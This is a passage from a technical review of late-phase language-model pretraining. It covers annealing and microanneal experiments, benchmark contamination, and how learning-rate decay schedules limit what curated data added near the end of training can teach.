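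So the value of the curated text depended on the learning rate schedule. Li and colleagues suspect that the learning rate at the end of a cosine run is too low for the model to adapt to new data, but they had not yet tested this. Whatever the cause, the 19.5 points on GSM8K for OLMo 2 measure the value of the new data under one particular decay.

For instruction data, Li and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison. Two runs branched from the same checkpoint and decayed over 50,000 steps, both with extra curated text, and one also had 7% instruction data. That run scored higher on seven of eight tests:

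| Test | Without instructions | With 7% instructions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.75 | 51.21 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exam questions) | 42.35 | 49.79 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 43.61 | 52.41 |
| ARC-Challenge | 42.75 | 59.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 61.61 | 78.86 |
| HellaSwag | 63.21 | 57.80 |
| GSM8K | 12.81 | 28.89 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.20 | 18.29 |

In the two released models, the benefit of instruction data is not limited to exam-like questions. The HellaSwag task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, which is close to ordinary next-token prediction. The version with instruction data scores 80.69 on it, against 62.63 for the version without.

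In 2024, MiniCPM's developers tested whether adding instruction data during the decay still helps when fine-tuning follows. They decayed a 2.4-billion-parameter model once on pretraining data alone and once with high-quality text and fine-tuning data mixed in, then fine-tuned both versions on 4 billion tokens. After fine-tuning, the version decayed with the added data scored 50.9 on MMLU, compared with 44.6 for the other, and 42.3 on GSM8K, compared with 27.7. On MATH, a harder test, the scores were 5.4 and 5.1.

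They then checked whether more fine-tuning would have done as well. For a 1.2-billion-parameter model with a plain decay, doubling the fine-tuning from 6 to 12 billion tokens changed almost nothing, with C-Eval rising from 40.9 to 41.2. Adding the new data during the decay raised C-Eval to 49.1 with only 6 billion tokens of fine-tuning. But GSM8K fell from 34.2 to 31.8, so the large gain in mathematics at 2.4 billion parameters did not recur. The test also added the high-quality text and the fine-tuning data together, so it does not show which of them mattered.

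In *KletterMix*, Kraus, Härle and colleagues (2026) varied only the share of German text in the annealing data, from 0% to 20% of tokens. They started five runs from the same OLMo 3 checkpoint with 7 billion parameters and annealed each on about 12 billion tokens with the same schedule. The English text came from the ClimbMix corpus, and the German text was a translation of it.

| German share | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
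|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average on four German tests | 45.4 | 47.9 | 48.5 | 48.9 | 49.9 |

The German average rises by 4.5 points over the whole range, and more than half of that gain comes with the first 0.6 billion German tokens. The English average stays almost the same, at 66.3 without German text and 66.6 with the most. Since all five runs anneal in the same way, the learning rate cannot explain the difference. Each condition has only one run, so the differences between neighbouring doses may be noise, but chance is unlikely to explain the steady rise across all five runs.

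The effect of the choice of corpus was harder to judge in a smaller experiment. Kraus and colleagues took a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on German web text and annealed it on one of two other German corpora. The model averaged 39.4 with their translated corpus and 37.6 with GermanWeb, which includes native web text, with standard errors of about 1.3 points each.

OLMo 3's developers made a much larger change to the mixture. They did two exploratory runs of 100 billion tokens, one without the mathematics, code and reasoning data and the other without the question-and-answer and instruction data, and used more of the remaining data in each.

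| Late mixture (100B tokens) | Science multiple choice | Other multiple choice | Written answers | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematics, code or reasoning | 66.3 | 78.1 | 72.5 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| No question-and-answer or instruction data | 62.5 | 69.6 | 65.9 | 60.8 | 35.6 |
| Final mixture | 66.4 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 57.3 | 31.2 |

The mathematics score more than doubles between the two lopsided mixtures, while the science multiple-choice score differs by less than four points. This agrees with OLMo 2's control run, in which new data mattered far more for mathematics than for multiple-choice questions. The mixture with the most mathematics and code scores highest on both, but scores about eight points lower than the final mixture on other multiple-choice questions.

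In another pair of 100-billion-token runs, the same team removed only the instruction data and reasoning traces from an intermediate mixture. Scores fell in every category, with mathematics dropping from 48.7 to 43.1.

### Microanneals

Full late-phase runs are too expensive for testing dozens of candidate sources. Walsh and colleagues therefore used microanneals, which work as follows:

1. Pick one source, or a small group of sources, to test.
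2. Add about the same amount of general web text, so that the model does not drift too far from its earlier data.
3. Start from the pretrained checkpoint and train on this half-and-half mixture, lowering the learning rate to zero over the length of the short run.
4. Compare the scores with those of the checkpoint before the run.

They ran 19 microanneals on a total of 130 billion tokens, an average of under 7 billion each. Three full 50-billion-token runs would have used more. They used the GSM8K sample to measure mathematical ability and MMLU to check that the model kept its general knowledge.

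| Mathematics data in the run | Tokens | MMLU | GSM8K sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | – | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Five small sources, 35% of the run | 0.58B | 60.1 | 63.5 |
| The same sources, 12% of the run | 1.72B | 60.9 | 61.0 |
| The same sources, two copies | 0.80B | 60.3 | 66.0 |
| The same sources, four copies | 1.57B | 60.5 | 65.0 |
| TinyGSM, answers in code | 3.17B | 60.4 | 25.0 |
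| TinyGSM, rewritten in prose | 6.40B | 61.4 | 65.5 |
| TinyGSM, rewritten, two copies | 12.6B | 62.1 | 70.0 |

Adding the small sources more than doubles the model's score, although they contain only about 200 million tokens, or 0.005% of what it had already been trained on. Diluting them with more web text makes little difference. A second copy may help slightly, but a change of 2.5 points on 200 problems is only weak evidence of that.

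The format of the TinyGSM answers makes a large difference. The score drops slightly to 25.0 with answers in code, but reaches 65.5 with the Qwen model's prose versions. Walsh and colleagues point out that only 2% of the pretraining data was code, so the model could make little use of answers in that form. The rewritten version is also about twice as long, and its explanations come from a model family that is much better at this test. The base version of that Qwen model scores 81.5 on GSM8K. Rewriting works, but some of the gain may come from the Qwen model's reasoning as well as the more readable format.

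Comparing a microanneal with the checkpoint before it doesn't isolate the effect of the new data, because the learning rate has also fallen. This matters a good deal for multiple-choice tests but hardly at all for GSM8K, where annealing on the old data didn't improve the score. OLMo 3's developers therefore changed the standard procedure. They annealed on 5 billion tokens from the candidate source mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared the result with a control run of 10 billion tokens of web text alone.

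Compared with this baseline, multiple-choice questions made from Reddit threads raised MMLU from 55.6 to 58.8 but lowered GSM8K from 22.4 to 21.2. In a 5-billion-token version of the test, new reasoning data raised GSM8K from 18.4 to 26.8 and the programming test HumanEval from 7.9 to 19.5, while MMLU fell from 55.2 to 53.7. Individual sources, like whole mixtures, therefore improved some scores while lowering others. For their mathematics sources, however, the developers report gains over the checkpoint before annealing, so those figures include any effect of the falling learning rate.

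A microanneal also cannot show how sources work together. Two datasets might each look valuable alone because both teach the model to write out its steps, but adding the second to the first might then bring little further gain. OLMo 3's developers checked for this with full-length trial runs, which they call integration tests. Between the first and fifth rounds, the average score rose from 49.7 to 53.1, with most of the improvement in mathematics (47.4 to 57.1). The better mixtures kept an advantage when the developers briefly fine-tuned each trial model and tested it again, with that average rising from 35.2 to 37.3.

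Meta ran larger tests of the same kind. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes taking an 8-billion-parameter model halfway through training and lowering its learning rate to zero over 40 billion tokens, with 30% of the tokens from the new dataset and 70% from the usual mixture. Meta found this more efficient than running a scaling-law study for every small dataset, which would require training a series of models of different sizes. Each test uses about six times as many tokens as an average OLMo 2 microanneal, but the lower share of new data is closer to what a single source would have in a real late mixture.

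### Practising for the exam

All of these experiments measure the value of data by benchmark scores, and developers choose late data partly to raise those scores. The gains may therefore reflect preparation for particular benchmarks more than better mathematics or broader knowledge.

OLMo 2's mathematics data give some support to the objection. Walsh and colleagues included the GSM8K training problems, rewritten versions of them, and 7,924 synthetic problems made by changing the numbers in the originals. TinyGSM adds millions of problems in the same style.

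There is also evidence that the models retain traces of these training problems. *OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OLMo 2's training texts can be distinguished from similar texts that it never saw. It measured the probability that a detection method ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is chance. The best simple method, which divides the model's loss on a text by the text's compressed size, scored 0.59 on pretraining texts and 0.78 on mid-training texts, averaged over four model sizes. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of data, because curated mathematics such as GSM8K was much easier to detect than anything else.

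On the mid-training texts, detection improved from 0.67 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.85 for the largest. But the larger models also trained on mixtures that repeated the mathematics two or four times, so repetition may explain part of the increase.

Memorising the GSM8K training problems cannot directly account for the 43.4-point gain, because the gain was measured on different problems. Walsh and colleagues used 200 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems to choose their data and report final results only on the other 1,119. The training problems also did not have much effect in small amounts. They made up 0.003% of the filtered web mixture, or about 1.5 million tokens, and that mixture scored only 28.5, whereas the mixture that added instructions scored 46.0 without them. Meta saw a large effect in its own test, in which annealing with the GSM8K and MATH training sets improved the 8-billion-parameter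 Llama 3 by 24.0% and 6.4% on the corresponding validation sets. Meta left such data out of the final phase so that the benchmarks would still measure how well the model handles unfamiliar tasks.

Familiarity with the answer format is harder to rule out as an explanation. In one microanneal, OLMo 3's developers kept the chat markers in the instruction data, which they removed from the final version. The model then printed those markers in its answers, the scoring program could no longer read the answers, and the GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0. When ordinary text replaced the markers, the score was 46.02. Nothing suggests that the model had lost its ability to do arithmetic. If a format can hide a skill, some late data may raise scores by revealing a skill the model already had. MiniCPM's experiment partly addresses this concern, because both versions of that model had practice with instructions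 during fine-tuning, yet the one with the richer decay data usually remained ahead.

Leaked test questions are a more serious problem for some results. Walsh and colleagues filtered their instruction dataset, FLAN, by removing any document that shared at least 10% of its word sequences with a benchmark item. OLMo 3's developers later reused that filtered dataset and built a more thorough search tool. The tool looks up short word sequences taken at regular intervals from each document, and when one matches a benchmark, it extends the search in both directions to measure the overlap. The developers found that FLAN was among the most contaminated sources, and across all sources they found complete validation or test sets of some benchmarks.

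They then repeated the 100-billion-token anneal with and without the contaminated text. Removing it substantially lowered scores on DROP, the reading test SQuAD and the Minerva mathematics problems. The clean-up also removed more than 60,000 DROP training examples, so part of the decline may come from losing useful training data rather than leaked test answers. Either way, the result casts doubt on the 20-point rise in OLMo 2's DROP score. On GSM8K, the model did better after the clean-up, even though the tool had found the whole benchmark in the data. This is likely because the leaked copies were formatted differently from the test.

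The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 also improved on three tests that played no part in choosing the data, gaining 5.8 points on AGIEval, 3.6 on MMLU Pro and 3.4 on TriviaQA. On the tests that did guide the choice, excluding DROP, it gained about 4.6 points on average, so there is little sign that the team tuned its mixture to those tests. But annealing on the old mixture might also have produced gains of this size, so the results are stronger evidence for the late phase as a whole than for the new data.

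Tests with different kinds of problems make it easier to see how far the gains in mathematics transfer. When OLMo 3's developers ran a microanneal on the OLMo 2 mathematics data, scores rose by 38.2 points on GSM8K and by 10.4 on MATH, a harder test. A dataset modelled on MATH's training problems raised scores by 13.2 points on MATH and 13.9 on GSM8K. Each dataset improved both scores, so the model learned more than the style of one test. But the OLMo 2 data helped most on GSM8K, the test the team had built them for, and that rise greatly overstates the general improvement in mathematics.

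## How does the learning rate decide what late data can teach?

Lowering the learning rate improves the model by averaging out the noise from individual batches, but it also reduces how much each new batch can change it. The model therefore learns less per token from selected data during a decay than it would at the full rate, and it learns almost nothing from data in the last few steps.

### One parameter, three schedules

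Suppose a parameter θ starts at 0 and late data pull it towards 1. Each step closes a fraction η of the remaining gap:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta_t(1-\theta_t)$$

After n steps, the gap that remains depends almost entirely on the sum of the learning rates:

$$1-\theta_n = \prod_{t}(1-\eta_t) \approx e^{-\sum_t \eta_t}$$

At a constant rate of 0.01, the parameter reaches about 0.63 after 100 steps. If the rate instead falls linearly from 0.01 to 0 on the same data, the sum of the rates is halved and the parameter reaches about 0.40. If the rate falls from 0.001 to 0, again on the same data, the parameter reaches about 0.05.

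To show the benefit of the decay, each batch in this example pulls the parameter towards 1 plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the mean final value ± the standard deviation across many runs.

| Learning rate | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.01 | 0.63 ± 0.066 | 1.00 ± 0.071 |
| From 0.01 to 0 | 0.40 ± 0.044 | 0.99 ± 0.037 |
| From 0.001 to 0 | 0.05 ± 0.006 | 0.39 ± 0.014 |

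Decaying the learning rate from 0.01 over 100 steps cuts the noise by a third but reduces learning by more than a third. Decaying it over 1,000 steps cuts the noise by nearly half and reduces learning by less than 1%. A decay sacrifices little learning if the model has time to learn most of what it can from the data before the rate gets small.

Li and colleagues suspect that the learning rate at the end of a cosine run is too low for late curated text to help. The sum of learning rates can also be used to estimate roughly how much lower it is than under WSD. Suppose both schedules have the same peak, WSD decays linearly to zero over the last tenth of the run, and cosine has the usual floor of a tenth of the peak. Over that last tenth, the average rate is 50% of the peak under WSD and about 11% under cosine. Curated text added during this period would get almost five times as much total learning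 rate under WSD.

### The river valley

Real models have billions of parameters, and some combinations of them respond to training much faster than others. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, picture the loss as a valley with steep sides and a river that slopes gently along the bottom. The simplest version has two parameters:

$$L(x_1,x_2) = \tfrac{\gamma}{2}x_1^2 - x_2$$

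Here x₁ is the position across the valley, γ is the steepness of its sides, and x₂ is the distance downstream. Gradient noise makes x₁ swing from side to side, while x₂ increases by the learning rate η at every step. A higher learning rate therefore gives faster progress downstream but larger swings across the valley.

Wen and colleagues proved a more general version for a straight river in d dimensions, with noise of variance σ² in every direction across it. After k steps at a constant rate, the expected loss is approximately

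$$\mathbb{E}[L] \approx L_{\text{river}}(\eta k) + \frac{(d-1)\,\eta\,\sigma^2}{2}$$

The first term is the loss at the model's position along the river. The second is the model's average height above the river, which is proportional to the learning rate. During the stable phase of WSD, the second term keeps the loss high even as the model progresses downstream. Decaying the learning rate removes most of that term, so the loss drops sharply within a few thousand steps.

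They tested this picture on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. They trained it at a constant rate and blended the parameters of the checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens in varying proportions. The blends had a lower loss than either checkpoint, as they would if the two lay on opposite sides of a valley. They then repeated the last 5 billion tokens with a decaying rate, and the loss of the blends fell smoothly from the first checkpoint to the second.

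Wen and colleagues suggest that the steep directions come from tokens that are hard to predict. They invented a language in which nearly all residents of some cities have the same name, while names in other cities vary widely. For a simple model of this language, they proved that the curvature of the loss for each city equals 1 − Σp², where p is the share of residents with each name. This value is close to zero when one name dominates and larger when many names are common.

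When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences in this language, the decay helped most for cities with varied names (rank correlation 0.39). Cities with predictable names did slightly better at a constant rate. If this holds for real text, a model learns facts with one likely continuation best before the rate falls, and the decay mainly improves its probabilities where several continuations are plausible. But a small experiment with invented names is weak evidence about mathematics or encyclopedias. The theory also assumes that the data stay the same, while a new mixture changes the shape of the valley.

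### The model as a moving average

Another way to see the effect of the schedule is to ask how much each batch contributes to the final parameters. Most language models are trained with AdamW, an optimiser that scales each parameter's gradient by its typical recent size. At each step it also shrinks every parameter slightly, by an amount set by the weight decay λ. With u_t for the scaled gradient, the update is

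$$\theta_t = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} + \eta_t\lambda\,x_t, \qquad x_t = -\frac{u_t}{\lambda}$$

This has the same form as the one-parameter example, with ηλ in place of η. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, use it to write the final parameters as a weighted average of all the updates x_i in a run of T steps. The weight of update i is

$$c_i = \eta_i\lambda \prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda)$$

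The factor η_iλ is large if the learning rate was high when the model trained on the batch. The product is the fraction of the batch's contribution that remains after the later steps.

At a constant learning rate, the last batch has the largest weight, and the weights shrink exponentially for earlier batches. A decay lowers the weights of the last updates and raises those of earlier ones, so the average covers more updates and contains less noise. If the decay is too abrupt, the last updates have almost no weight. In the 1,000-step example with decay from 0.01, the last batch has a weight of 0.00001, while the batch 316 steps before the end has the largest weight, 0.0019.

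Reducing this noise can lower the loss as much as training on far more data. In *Straight to Zero*, a 610-million-parameter model reached a lower loss after 80 tokens per parameter when its learning rate fell linearly to zero than after 200 when the rate fell to a tenth of its peak. Linear decay to zero also did slightly better than cosine decay to zero, in which the rate becomes very small sooner.

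The moving-average view is an approximation because each update depends on the parameters at the time it is computed. An early update suited a model that has since changed, so it may help less than its weight suggests.

### Measuring what the model retains

A direct way to find out which batches a model has retained is to test the finished model on its own training data. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, call the result a training re-evaluation curve, or TREC. They build it in three steps:

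1. Train a model on a uniform mixture in random order, and record which batch came at which step.
2. Run the finished model on every batch again, in the same order and without further training.
3. Plot the loss against the step at which each batch first appeared, averaged over about 100 neighbouring steps.

If B_t is the batch at step t and θ_T are the final parameters, the curve is

$$L_{\text{re}}(t) = L(B_t;\theta_T)$$

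The curve has a valley, though it would be flat if the model retained all the batches equally well, because they are all of the same kind. Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, found the same pattern in a 210-million-parameter model. Before the decay, the model had the lowest loss on the batches it had seen most recently. After the decay, the curve was U-shaped, because the learning rate was close to zero when the model saw the last batches.

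The position of the valley depends on the learning rate schedule and on the fraction of the run over which AdamW averages its updates:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\eta\lambda T}$$

Here η is the peak learning rate. Bergsma and colleagues varied the learning rate, weight decay and batch size, and found that runs with the same τ had curves of almost the same shape. A larger τ moves the valley earlier, because older updates keep more of their weight.

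They also found a formula that predicts the shape of the curve before training. With s for the fraction of training completed and c(s) for the moving-average weight, scaled to a maximum of 1, it is

$$\hat{L}_{\text{re}}(s) = 1 - \sqrt{c(s)}\; s^{m}$$

The factor s^m reduces the effect of early updates, which become less useful as the model changes. Bergsma and colleagues used models with 111 million parameters to estimate how m depends on τ and on the number of tokens per parameter. For a model 30 times as large, the predicted and measured curves had a correlation of 0.99.

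### Does the curve show where to put the best data?

A model may retain a batch well without improving from it, so Bergsma and colleagues tested whether selected data help most when placed in the valley. They trained 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens, with 5 billion from a code-rich mixture and 45 billion containing no text from GitHub. For each of three learning rate schedules, they trained ten models, each with the code-rich text in a different tenth of the run. They measured the loss on held-out text from the code-rich mixture.

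Under every schedule, the best tenth of the run for the data was the one where the curve was lowest. One schedule cut the learning rate to 1% of its peak after 70% of the run. With that schedule, the best position was before the cut, even though the ordinary training loss fell quickly after it. With a linear decay to zero, the last tenth was best, which agrees with common practice. However, the curve turns upwards in the final steps, so a smaller amount of data might do better slightly earlier.

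Bergsma and colleagues also trained models with the code-rich text spread evenly over the whole run. Only the best of the ten positions produced better models than this even spread, and placing the text badly produced worse ones.

The largest test used a model with 3.9 billion parameters, trained on 900 billion tokens as its learning rate fell to zero. Bergsma and colleagues raised the rate again and trained for 18 billion more tokens, including 1.3 billion from a mixture with extra mathematics. They placed this mixture either around the middle of the new phase, where the curve was low, or at the end. The middle position gave a lower loss on held-out mathematical web pages at all three peak learning rates they tried.

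This result is unsurprising given the sum of learning rates at each position. The mathematics data took up 234 of 3,303 steps, and in the middle position it started at step 1,980. With a linear decay to zero, the learning rates over those steps add up to about ten times the total over the last 234. The test is therefore good evidence against putting a small dataset in the last few per cent of such a decay. It is weaker evidence about exactly where the best position is, since it compared only two.

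Developers also cannot use the curve to choose a learning rate. In the 3.9-billion-parameter test, the highest rate produced the deepest valley but the worst results on held-out text. Even with the mathematics in the better position, that model did worse than before the extra training. Bergsma and colleagues suspect that the high rate led it to memorise the new text without learning much that carries over to other text.

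### Why did Llama 3 405B gain so little?

When Meta annealed Llama 3 on benchmark training sets, the 8-billion-parameter model improved greatly on GSM8K, but the 405-billion-parameter model's performance barely changed. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta suggests that the larger model already reasons well enough not to need training examples from these benchmarks.

Bergsma and colleagues offer a different explanation. In the final phase of Meta's recipe for the 405B model, which reportedly used 40 million tokens, the learning rate falls from 8 × 10⁻⁷, a hundredth of the peak, to zero. The two or three steps in this phase together amount to less than 3% of one step at the peak rate, so the model could hardly have learned anything from them.

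The arithmetic is right, but it may not apply to the benchmark test, because Meta does not say which schedule that test used. The test must have been a separate run, since the final phase contained no benchmark training sets. Among its trial anneals, Meta gives a schedule only for the 40-billion-token tests of new datasets on an 8B model.

The 8B result is also hard to reconcile with the proposed explanation. Meta used similar recipes for its smaller models, and three steps at a tiny rate could not plausibly have raised the 8B model's GSM8K score by 24.0%. Meta must have used more steps or a higher rate in the 8B test. It may have changed the schedule for the 405B model, but its account contains no evidence of this.

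If the 40 million tokens are a misprint for 40 billion, the final phase would have about 2,500 steps. Their learning rates would add up to about as much as 12 steps at the peak rate, which is still small but no longer negligible.

Meta's explanation is the more likely of the two because it fits the OLMo 2 results somewhat better. The largest of those models also gained least on GSM8K. A high starting score is a less convincing reason on MATH, where even the fully post-trained 405B model scored only 73.8. Only repeating the test with a known schedule and the same total learning rate could settle the question.

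### How long should the decay last?

Tests on unchanged data show how long the learning rate must decay to remove the noise, and in most of them 10–20% of the run works best. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024) explains that a longer decay removes more noise but leaves fewer steps at the full rate. Wen and colleagues found almost no difference between decays of 8% and 12% in models with up to 1.2 billion parameters. The starting point mattered more, and in one run a decay that began just after a sudden spike in the loss ended with a loss 0.02 higher.

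The best percentage seems to fall as runs get longer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training*, fitted a formula for a 1-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, a type that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Their formula gives these values:

| Length of run | Best share for decay | Best length of decay |
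|---|---|---|
| 30,000 steps | 35% | 10,400 steps |
| 100,000 steps | 11% | 11,100 steps |
| 300,000 steps | 4% | 11,800 steps |

The best decay lasts nearly the same number of steps in each case. That makes sense if decay mainly serves to remove noise, because the noise at a constant learning rate does not keep growing as the run gets longer. It also agrees with the earlier finding that 10,000 steps of decay were nearly enough for a run of 200,000.

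Wang and colleagues found that the best share of training to spend on learning rate decay hardly changed with model size but rose with the peak learning rate, since a higher peak adds more noise. They estimated most of these values from fitted loss curves rather than training a separate model for every decay length. They also found that the exact share matters less in longer runs.

*IMU-1* (Grigorev, 2026) reports results that appear to favour a longer decay, but the differences probably reflect something other than decay length. In a 70-million-parameter model trained for 9,000 steps, a 20% decay ended with a loss of 3.125, compared with 3.234 for 10% and 3.172 for 30%. The run with no decay reached 3.188, which is better than the 10% run, and a short decay should not do worse than none.

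The shape of the decay also matters. Dremov and colleagues trained nine models for each shape, all from the same checkpoint but each with the data in a different order. Shapes that kept the learning rate high for longer produced models that were further apart than those from shapes that lowered it early, but averaging their parameters gave a better model. The best individual models came from shapes in between, such as an immediate drop to 70% of the constant rate followed by a linear decay to zero.

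Averaging models can replace part of the decay, which would let the model train on new data at a higher learning rate. Dremov and colleagues ran four decays from one checkpoint, each on different data, and averaged the resulting models. The average was better than the individual models, and decay shapes that kept the learning rate high gained the most from averaging. A single longer run on all the same data was better still.

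All of these tests measure only how quickly a decay removes noise. When a new mixture is introduced at the start of the decay, the model also has to learn from it during those same steps. In the one-parameter example, 100 steps of decay removed a third of the noise but left the parameter at only 0.40. A decay that is long enough for the old data may therefore be too short for the new data, unless the developer introduces the new data earlier or designs the mixture and the schedule together.

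## Should the best data be saved for the end?

The best data usually help most when they come late in training but before the learning rate has fallen far. If the rate is already low by then, introducing them earlier and mixing them with web text works better. Small datasets that the model reads many times are a separate case, because the main risk with them is memorisation.

There are two arguments for putting the best data last. Each update changes parameters that earlier data shaped, so a model partly forgets what it learned long before the end of training. Later updates also average out the gradient noise from earlier batches, but the noise from the last few batches stays in the finished model, so curated text should come last if it produces less noise than web text. The main argument against putting the best data last is that most learning-rate schedules make updates very small near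 the end of training, which limits how much the model can learn from that data.

### The same data in a different order

Before training Nanbeige4, Boss Zhipin directly tested the effect of data order. According to the *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report*, it trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. The data consisted of 500 billion medium-quality tokens, used once, and 250 billion high-quality tokens, used twice. One model was trained on an even mixture of all this data. The other was trained first on the medium-quality data and one copy of the high-quality data, then on the second copy alone. Both finished with learning-rate decay on the same 100 billion tokens.

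| Test | Even mixture | High-quality copy last |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.1 | 34.3 |
| CMATH (Chinese school mathematics) | 34.5 | 39.5 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 29.3 | 31.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 49.2 | 50.6 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exam questions) | 50.3 | 51.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 16.9 | 18.6 |

The data and the learning rates were the same, so the difference must come from the order of the data or from chance. A gain of 1.4 points on MMLU could easily be noise, but all six scores rose. Mathematics improved most, probably because the company's quality score gives more weight to reasoning than to knowledge.

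In that test, the model trained on the reordered text at the full learning rate. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, studied what happens when the rate falls as data quality rises. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens of web text, in random order or sorted from the lowest quality score to the highest. At a constant rate, the sorted order gave a clearly lower validation loss. Most of that advantage disappeared under cosine and WSD schedules.

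They then varied the length of the learning rate decay from zero to 37% of the run, and the final rate from the full peak to a three-hundredth of it. Sorting the data helped less as the decay got longer and the final rate got lower. They also tried splitting the data into three parts and sorting each part separately, so that the model saw good text at three points in the run. With a cosine schedule, this did better than one long sort but worse than random order.

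Luo and colleagues found two ways to keep the benefit of putting the best data last. They could stop the decay at about a third of the peak learning rate, or hold the rate constant and average the last few checkpoints, which removes noise without shrinking the updates. Combining the two raised the average benchmark score by 1.64% over random order with a standard decay. In a two-phase run with high-quality data in the second phase, sorting combined with averaging gained 1.2%.

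For shuffled data, by contrast, Bergsma and colleagues found in *Straight to Zero* that the learning rate should fall to zero. The best final rate therefore depends on the order of the data, and a developer who tests sorted data only with the usual schedule may wrongly conclude that sorting is useless. Luo and colleagues measured validation loss on high-quality text, the kind the sorted model read last, which somewhat favours late placement. Their benchmark gains are less open to this objection, but they are modest.

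### Spending a fixed budget of mathematics

Developers more often have to decide when to use one valuable dataset than how to sort every document. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) studies when to use such a dataset in more than 250 runs. The researchers pretrained a 630-million-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of web text at a constant learning rate. They then trained from that checkpoint for another 21 billion tokens, or 10,000 steps, with a fixed amount of mathematical data.

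In the smallest of three budgets, mathematics made up 10% of the extra tokens, enough to fill 1,000 of the 10,000 steps. It could make up all of the last 1,000 steps, 20% of the last 5,000, or 10% of all 10,000. Fresh web text filled the rest, so spreading the mathematics out also meant mixing in more of this text as replay. The researchers compared the final loss on held-out mathematical text.

Putting pure mathematics at the end gave the highest loss when the learning rate fell linearly over all 10,000 steps, but the lowest when the rate was constant and everything else was the same.

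The sum of learning rates explains much of this reversal. For the totals in the table, each step's learning rate, as a fraction of the peak, is multiplied by the share of mathematics in that step's data, and the results are added up. The totals are calculated from the published schedules, in which the learning rate falls to a fiftieth of its peak.

| Learning rate | Placement of the mathematics | Total learning rate on mathematics | Final loss on mathematics |
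|---|---|---|---|
| Falls over all 10,000 steps | 100% of the last 1,000 steps | 69 | 1.679 |
| Falls over all 10,000 steps | 20% of the last 5,000 | 265 | 1.611 |
| Falls over all 10,000 steps | 10% throughout | 510 | 1.620 |
| Falls over the last 1,000 | 100% of the last 1,000 | 510 | 1.539 |
| Falls over the last 400 | 100% of the last 1,000 | 804 | 1.516 |
| Constant | 100% of the last 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.542 |

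With the long decay, saving the mathematics data for the end cuts the total learning rate applied to it to about a quarter of the total when the data is spread over the last half of training. With a constant rate, the total is 1,000 wherever the data is placed, so placing it early has no advantage and only the arguments for placing it late remain.

The loss depends on more than the total. Two of the schedules have the same total, 510, but the loss is 0.08 lower for the one with all the mathematics at the end. The constant learning rate has the highest total but not the lowest loss, because it never removes the noise.

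These gaps are much larger than the variation between runs. For six settings, the researchers trained two more models with different examples or a different order, and the standard deviation of the final loss was at most 0.002. However, all the repeats started from the same checkpoint, so they do not measure how much the results would vary between separately pretrained models.

The same reversal occurred with the two larger budgets. The next table gives the lowest loss for each learning rate schedule when the mathematics data is introduced in one jump, with the share that produced it in brackets.

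| Mathematics as a share of the 21B tokens | Rate falls throughout | Constant rate | Rate falls from the first mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6108 (20%) | 1.5420 (100%) | 1.5394 (100%) |
| 25% | 1.5024 (40%) | 1.4717 (100%) | 1.4475 (100%) |
| 47.75% | 1.4194 (70%) | 1.4217 (100%) | 1.3826 (100%) |

For the two smaller budgets, even not decaying the learning rate was better than decaying it over the whole phase. The best mixture could not make up for the low learning rate.

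### Why the ranking reverses

The researchers also derived the reversal from a simplified model with a quadratic loss. This model divides what a language model learns into features shared by web text and mathematics, features specific to mathematics, and features specific to web text. Both kinds of text train the shared features equally, and the features specific to web text do not affect the loss on mathematics. The placement of the mathematics data in training therefore affects that loss only through the features specific to mathematics.

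Take one such feature. Let θ be its distance from the best value, λ the curvature of the loss, γ_t the share of mathematics in step t, and ξ_t the gradient noise, with variance ν. One training step is

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t\left(\gamma_t\lambda\,\theta_{t-1} + \xi_t\right)$$

Without noise, the error shrinks exponentially with the sum of the learning rates, as in the earlier one-parameter example, except that each rate now counts in proportion to the share of mathematics. Write R_s for the total learning rate that mathematics receives after step s:

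$$R_s = \sum_{t>s}\eta_t\gamma_t$$

Over the whole phase, the initial error θ₀ shrinks to θ₀e^(−λR₀). Since the loss is ½λθ², the remaining error contributes ½λθ₀²e^(−2λR₀) to the loss, which is the bias term.

Noise adds a second contribution. At step s it moves the parameter by η_sξ_s, a random amount with variance η_s²ν. Later training on mathematics shrinks the displacement by e^(−λR_s), and so shrinks its variance by e^(−2λR_s). The noise in different steps is independent, so the variances add up, and their sum gives the variance term. Adding the two terms for every feature i specific to mathematics gives

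$$\mathbb{E}[L] \approx A + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_{i,0}^2\,e^{-2\lambda_iR_0}}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i\lambda_i\nu_i\sum_s \eta_s^2\,e^{-2\lambda_iR_s}}_{\text{variance}}$$

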